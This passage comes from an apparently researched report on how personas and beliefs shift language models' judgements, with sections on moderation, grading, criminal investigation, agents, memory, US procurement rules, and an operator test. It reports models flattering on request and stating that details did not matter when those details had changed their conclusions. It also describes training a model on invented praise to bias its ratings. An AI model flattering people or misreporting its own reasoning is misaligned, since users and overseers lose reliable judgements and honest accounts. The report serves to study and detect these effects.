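Older unlearning methods were much less consistent than PACE. One of them almost eliminated requested sycophancy in Llama, and reduced general ability less than PACE did, but had no effect on requested sycophancy in Gemma. PACE sometimes did more damage than the table shows. Removing apathy from Gemma lowered its general ability by 5.7 points, and removing hallucination lowered the quality of its answers from 80 to 68 out of 100.

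The removal of sycophancy was also incomplete. When another model prompted Llama for sycophancy in five different ways, the forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5. Impoliteness did not return under the same attack.

These results show that a model can lose the ability to flatter on request, but not that it flatters less when nobody asks it to, which matters more for objectivity. Li and colleagues also measured whether the model could still adopt the opposite persona, but that score doesn't cover unrelated personas. Unlearning suits a trait that nobody should be able to request. It is a poor fit for a landlord persona, because a novelist who wants that persona would lose it too. Unlearning also requires access to the model's weights.

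### Separating the judgement from the wording

An operator can split the work into two model calls. In the first, the model receives the question and the evidence without a persona and returns its verdict, figures and caveats. In the second, the model receives that result with the persona and rewrites it in the character's voice.

Leaving the persona out of the first call's prompt prevents it from affecting that call, without relying on the model to follow an instruction to ignore it. Blocking attention inside a model has a similar purpose, but it also removes influences that the operator wants. The answer-then-revise method that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested is a weaker safeguard, because the persona can still change the substance during the revision.

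In *Decoupling Logic from Persona*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) tested a stricter separation on two small models, using two calls. The first call receives only the current message and basic facts about the user. The second receives the first call's output, the persona and the whole conversation. In one task, a tired user plans to drink three energy drinks before a pitch to investors, and the model must reply as one of two characters, Goku or Makima. The right advice is to avoid caffeine, take a nap and use cold water.

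The researchers compared this with a single prompt that contained everything and with a two-call version in which the first call could see the conversation. The table gives judgement quality for Llama-3.1-8B on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row adds to the one above it.

| What the conversation contained | Single prompt | Two calls | Two calls, history in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current message | 0.67 | 0.66 | not reported |
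| A misleading earlier conversation | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| A long, anxious message | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Extra examples of the character's speech | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The score for two calls stays the same by design, since the first call receives an identical prompt every time. The single prompt's score falls so far partly because of formatting. A reply without the required structure scores 0.15 regardless of its content, and most of the low scores came from such replies. When the researchers scored the full text instead, the score fell less, from 0.78 to 0.38.

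The experiment is better evidence about misleading conversations than about personas. When given only the current message, the single prompt did as well as the two calls, even though it contained the character. An earlier round with short, clean prompts gave the same result, 0.59 against 0.58. In Llama, the two calls kept most of their advantage even when the first could see the conversation, so giving the judgement its own call and output format helped without hiding the conversation. In the smaller Gemma model, that version's performance dropped sharply, as the single prompt's did, and the judgement held up only when the first call couldn't see the conversation. Hiding the conversation could still matter for a product, where a persona's earlier replies accumulate and may influence later ones. The two calls take longer, 28 seconds against 18 for the first reply on a laptop.

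The second call can also lose part of the judgement. In the round with clean prompts, the character's reply mentioned only 63% of the required actions with two calls, though this was better than the 38% with one. Fixed rules supplied the list of required actions in these tests, so the result doesn't show how faithfully a character passes on a model's own judgement. Nakatsu and Wang work for companies involved in the system and used only two tasks in the main experiment, so other teams need to repeat the work.

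An alternative that uses less compute is to keep one prompt and limit the persona to style. A template in *PersonaFactory* (2026) does this by listing the style's register, warmth and use of jargon, then requiring the model to keep every necessary fact and put correctness above style. This is clearer than a general request for objectivity because it specifies what the persona may change. But the style description is still in the prompt when the model makes its judgement, and the experiments on neutrality showed that models often let a trait affect choices it shouldn't.

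We don't yet know how well separation works on contested questions. To test it in the job-training example, a model with no persona could analyse the data and record a verdict, and the two opposed economists could then write reports based on its results. The method would have worked if readers who saw only the reports could recover that verdict from both. The economists might still mislead readers without changing the verdict, for example by moving the caveats to the end.

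The persona would also have to stay out of the whole analysis. The agents with opposed beliefs about immigration diverged while choosing methods, so a persona introduced before those choices could bias the result even if a neutral model delivers the verdict. The first call also has its own leanings, as the political tests with no persona show, so separation can't make the model's view of rent control impartial, although it can stop a landlord persona from changing that view.

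## What follows for products and institutions that assign roles to models?

An organisation that uses a model to sort, grade or decide should leave out the persona unless the task needs one, and test the finished prompt if it keeps one. The evidence is clearest in content moderation, where opposed personas flag different posts. In automated judging and criminal investigation, the model's own beliefs or details about people in the case influenced the results, so removing the persona would not be enough. An assigned belief can also affect which methods an AI data analyst chooses.

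### Content moderation

A platform with millions of posts to check may ask a model to flag the hateful ones. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) compared how models moderate content when they play characters with opposed politics. They had six open models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented characters, who ranged from schoolteachers to political activists, according to the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026). For each model, they selected 400 characters with extreme scores, then had the model play each one and judge the same posts or memes.

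Averaged over these personas, accuracy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the no-persona baseline in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, although Civelli and colleagues describe all the changes as negligible. Its accuracy on memes fell from 63.8% to 57.3%, and with a persona it flagged only 3% to 6% of them.

Opposed personas can have similar accuracy while making different mistakes, as the table shows for Llama-3.1-70B. The counts are per 10,000 posts, about 2,180 of them hateful, and are calculated from the rates that Civelli and colleagues report.

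| Result | Authoritarian-right personas | Libertarian-left personas |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 1,610 | 1,820 |
| Hateful posts missed | 570 | 360 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,540 | 1,850 |
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% |

The libertarian-left personas correctly flagged about 210 more hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. Accuracy differs by one point, but a platform would be choosing between two quite different moderation policies. In five of the six models, the libertarian-left personas flagged the largest share of content.

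The researchers also tested the three text models on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human annotators had labelled every post as hateful, so a perfect moderator would flag them all.

| Model | Target of the attack | Flagged by left-wing personas | Flagged by right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% |
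| Qwen2.5-32B | Left-wingers | 48.4% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Right-wingers | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

In the small Llama model, left-wing personas flagged more of everything. In the two larger models, personas on each side flagged more attacks on their own camp than the opposing personas did, which Civelli and colleagues call defensive bias. Most of the unevenness came from right-wing personas. Llama's flagged attacks on right-wingers far more often than attacks on left-wingers, while its left-wing personas treated the two targets almost alike. However, the attacks on one group may have been easier to recognise, and the models weren't tested without a persona, so the results don't show which personas moved further from the model's default. The test also included no harmless political criticism, so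 it didn't measure how often each side would censor it.

The same team's earlier paper, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), was more reassuring. It reported that political personas had minimal impact on hate speech detection, but it covered only one model and one image task.

Results from personas with extreme scores probably overstate the effect of an ordinary role. But the researchers selected these personas by their test answers, not by a political label, so an operator could pick one without noticing its politics. Adding personas improved accuracy by at most 1.3 points, which is a weak reason to take that risk.

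### Automated judges

Developers often have one model grade another's answers, and a school could use a model to grade essays. A model whose only persona is "impartial judge" may still favour one side. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could rate how persuasive an argument was without being influenced by whether they agreed with it.

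Their simplest items are single sentences with no argument. On a scale from 1 to 7, a model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1. When the researchers changed "can" to "cannot", the model gave the sentence a 6 and praised its reliance on evidence. Human raters gave both versions a 1. Across the harmful claims in the dataset, models rated the negated version higher by an average of between 0.8 points (Qwen3-4B) and 2.6 points (Aya-Expanse-8B).

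The researchers tried four prompts, including a fairly direct request for objectivity that told the model to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement. None of them fixed the bias on harmful or false claims, and explicit instructions to set agreement aside made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions.

Zahraei and colleagues then read the models' written reasoning in cases where a bare assertion had scored 5 or more. In 88% of these failures, the model noted that the sentence lacked evidence but still gave it a high score, often reasoning that the claim was generally accepted. This figure doesn't measure how often judges fail, because it covers only the failures. A judge's written comments can therefore identify a weakness that its score doesn't reflect, which resembles the neutrality gap between a model's reports and its choices.

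Training on one-sided text was evidently enough to bias a model's judgments of how persuasive statements are. The researchers trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising Dr. Soriel Anvik, a person they had invented. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. These shifts were among the largest, and the average was only a little over 1 point. A judge might reasonably score true statements higher because they are more persuasive to an informed reader, but that doesn't explain these results, since there are no facts about Anvik to know.

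An exam board that uses a model to grade essays can't solve this problem by removing the role. Comparing opposed roles may not reveal the problem, because the same trained belief could affect both. To detect it, the board would need to test the model on pairs of equally well-written essays that reach opposite conclusions. In the researchers' version of this test, Gemma-2-9B marked down good essays by 3.4 points when they defended harmful claims, and Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.2, so the choice of model matters. Asking the model to explain its reasoning is not a dependable fix, since it increased the bias in 40% of conditions.

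### Criminal investigation

A police force might ask a model to weigh the evidence against several suspects. In this case the persona consists of facts about the people in the file, not about the model or the user.

Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, started with murder mysteries that didn't mention anyone's gender, race or relationships, then added such details and checked whether the model's reasoning changed. The added details influenced every model they tested. Models would call a detail irrelevant to the judgement even though it had already affected their conclusion. Even when the conclusion stayed correct, the details had often changed the reasoning behind it. The largest model was the most stable, but several smaller models did better than much larger ones.

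Race and gender had relatively little effect. Relationships, especially hostile ones, had more. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers have concentrated on bias about identity and neglected bias about relationships. This is plausible, but a hostile relationship can also be evidence, because it may supply a motive. An old quarrel should not matter if the rest of the file rules a suspect out, but a detective should consider it if the case is still open. The results on race and gender are easier to interpret and more encouraging.

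Investigators should not treat a model's statement that it ignored a detail as evidence that it did. Before giving the model the file, they can remove details that are clearly irrelevant to the case. For details whose relevance is disputed, they can run the analysis with and without them and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Agents that carry out tasks

An agent's persona can affect its actions as well as its answers. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) gave three models 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. The models then played a card game, did household tasks in a simulated home, shopped online, ran commands on a computer and queried databases.

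Scores fell most in the card game. GPT-4o-mini dropped 19.1 points, from 78.2 with no persona to 59.1 with the persona of someone from America. DeepSeek-V3 dropped 26.2 points, from 71.2 to 45.0, with the persona of someone from Africa. That is more than a third of its original score, though Cao and colleagues call it a 26.2% degradation. On computer commands and database queries, most changes were within 2 to 5 points.

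Part of the loss may come from the short exchange that the researchers used to assign each persona at the start of the conversation, regardless of the identity assigned. The baseline left out this whole exchange. All six racial and regional personas lowered GPT-4o-mini's card score, by 7 to 19 points, as one would expect if the exchange itself did some harm. A neutral exchange of the same length would have been a better baseline. Comparing personas with each other avoids this problem, and the differences were still large. In the same game, DeepSeek-V3 scored 45.0 with the persona from Africa and 77.0 with the White persona.

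Cao and colleagues suggest that the results partly mirror human stereotypes, as when GPT-4o-mini did worst at household tasks with a labourer persona. Other results don't fit that explanation. A Christian persona cut DeepSeek-V3's card score from 71.2 to 48.5 but slightly helped GPT-4o-mini. Household scores moved in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 tasks, so a 4-point change may mean a difference of only two tasks. The study is better evidence that personas make performance unstable than that their effects follow stereotypes, and its models are now old. For an operator, that instability is reason enough to leave a fictional biography out of the prompt for an agent that only has to complete a task.

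### When nobody wrote the persona

Some products build up a user persona without a written instruction. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, which may reveal their job or politics. Researchers at Princeton tested whether this affects political answers in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, and reported preliminary results in the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

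The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each participant's account about candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. It sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants had told the researchers about their politics, but this information was not passed on to ChatGPT. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no information about the memory setting.

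ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, so the researchers asked twice in each setting. An answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote were outright endorsements. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

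This effect is small, and far smaller than the shifts that partisan personas cause on political questionnaires. It may still understate the full effect of personalisation, because the model can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. The AI judges could have their own leanings, but a constant lean would mostly cancel out when the researchers compare the two settings.

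To find the effect, a company that runs such a product has to test it with memory switched on, using accounts with realistic histories. Testing the bare model won't reveal the effect, because the bare model has no history with anyone. The company also can't remove the effect by deleting a persona, because the prompt doesn't contain one.

### What US procurement rules require

Under a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), US federal agencies must now include requirements about objectivity in their contracts for language models. The order tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless those judgements are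 "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order applies only to government purchases.

A user's request for a one-sided speech clearly falls within the exception. An operator's partisan persona in a hidden system prompt does not, because the end user did not ask for it and cannot see it. But the order also allows vendors to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. On a natural reading, a partisan assistant could therefore comply, but only if its partisanship is disclosed. A schoolteacher persona that shifts a model's politics is harder to classify, because nobody encoded a partisan judgement on purpose.

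*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gave more detailed guidance in December 2025. It keeps the exception and requires contract terms on both principles in new purchases. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. They may ask a vendor for its system prompts, the results of bias tests such as paired prompts on political topics, and details of any changes a reseller made to the model. The guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its own contracting staff in May.

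The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, has since softened its own wording. The law firm Venable (2026) reported that the GSA's June 2026 draft would have barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgements, including through system prompts. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause dropped this ban. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time.

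That clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon took the opposite approach a day later. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memo that states that compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory and provides contract templates for enforcing them. As of early December 2026, the order and the OMB guidance remain in force, but a vendor that sells the same chatbot to two agencies may have to agree to different terms with each.

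The word "unsolicited" suggests that GSA will not object to partisan content that a user requested, but it leaves open whether an agency that writes a role into its own system prompt has solicited any partisan content that results. Vendors' bias tests won't resolve this in practice, because paired prompts on political topics vary the subject of the question but not the model's role, and the vendor may run them before the agency adds its own instructions. An agency that assigns a role therefore needs to run its own test.

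### A test an operator can run

The test needs a set of realistic items, such as posts to moderate or essays to grade, and the exact prompt the product will use. The operator runs the same items under several conditions and changes one thing at a time:

1. **With and without the role.** Any difference is what the role adds to the model's default behaviour.
2. **With an opposed role.** A moderator persona from the left faces one from the right, or a landlord faces a tenant. This gives the persona gap.
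3. **With irrelevant details swapped.** The operator changes the persona's name or home town, or a suspect's race, and leaves everything else alone.
4. **With the role reworded.** A real persona effect should be clearly larger than the differences that rewording causes.

If the prompt also asks for objectivity, the operator repeats the runs without that request to see whether it does anything.

Small tests will miss effects that matter. For yes-or-no answers, the number of answers needed in each condition is approximately:

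n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical share of "yes" answers and d is the difference the operator wants to detect. The value of z₁ is 1.960 for a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. The value of z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05:

n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025 = 1,570

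An operator who wants to detect a 5-point difference near 50% therefore needs about 1,570 independent answers per condition. A 10-point difference takes about 390, and a 2.5-point difference about 6,280. The household scores in Cao and colleagues' study imply roughly 50 tasks per condition. By this formula, the smallest difference an operator could reliably detect with 50 tasks is about 28 points.

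Checking whether an objectivity instruction narrows the persona gap takes more answers, because it compares two differences, each with its own sampling error. To detect a 5-point narrowing, the operator needs about 3,140 answers in each of four conditions.

The hardest requirement is that the answers be independent. Putting one question to a model 1,570 times reveals a lot about that question but little about the rest of the product's work, so it is better to use many items. Giving both roles the same items can reduce the number needed. If c is the share of items on which the two conditions give different answers, the operator needs about 7.85 × c / d² items to detect a difference of d. When the answers differ on 15% of items, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 470 items, each answered once per condition. When they differ on half, as they would if the answers were unrelated and both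 rates were near 50%, the number is again 1,570.

An operator who tests 20 irrelevant details at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if none of them matters. A stricter threshold, such as 0.25% for each detail, keeps the overall risk of any false alarm near 5% but requires more items.

Operators comparing personas should count how many decisions change when the role changes, because average accuracy can hide those changes. Two moderator personas that are each right on 80% of posts could agree on every post if they make the same mistakes, or disagree on 40% of posts if their mistakes never overlap. Operators should also record missed posts separately from wrongly flagged ones and split all these counts by target, because a persona that protects its own side can gain as many correct decisions on posts targeting that side as it loses on posts targeting the other.

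If the role changes decisions that it shouldn't, the operator can drop it or have the model decide before adding the persona to the prompt. The operator has to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes, since Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects measured under one wording poorly predicted the effects under another.
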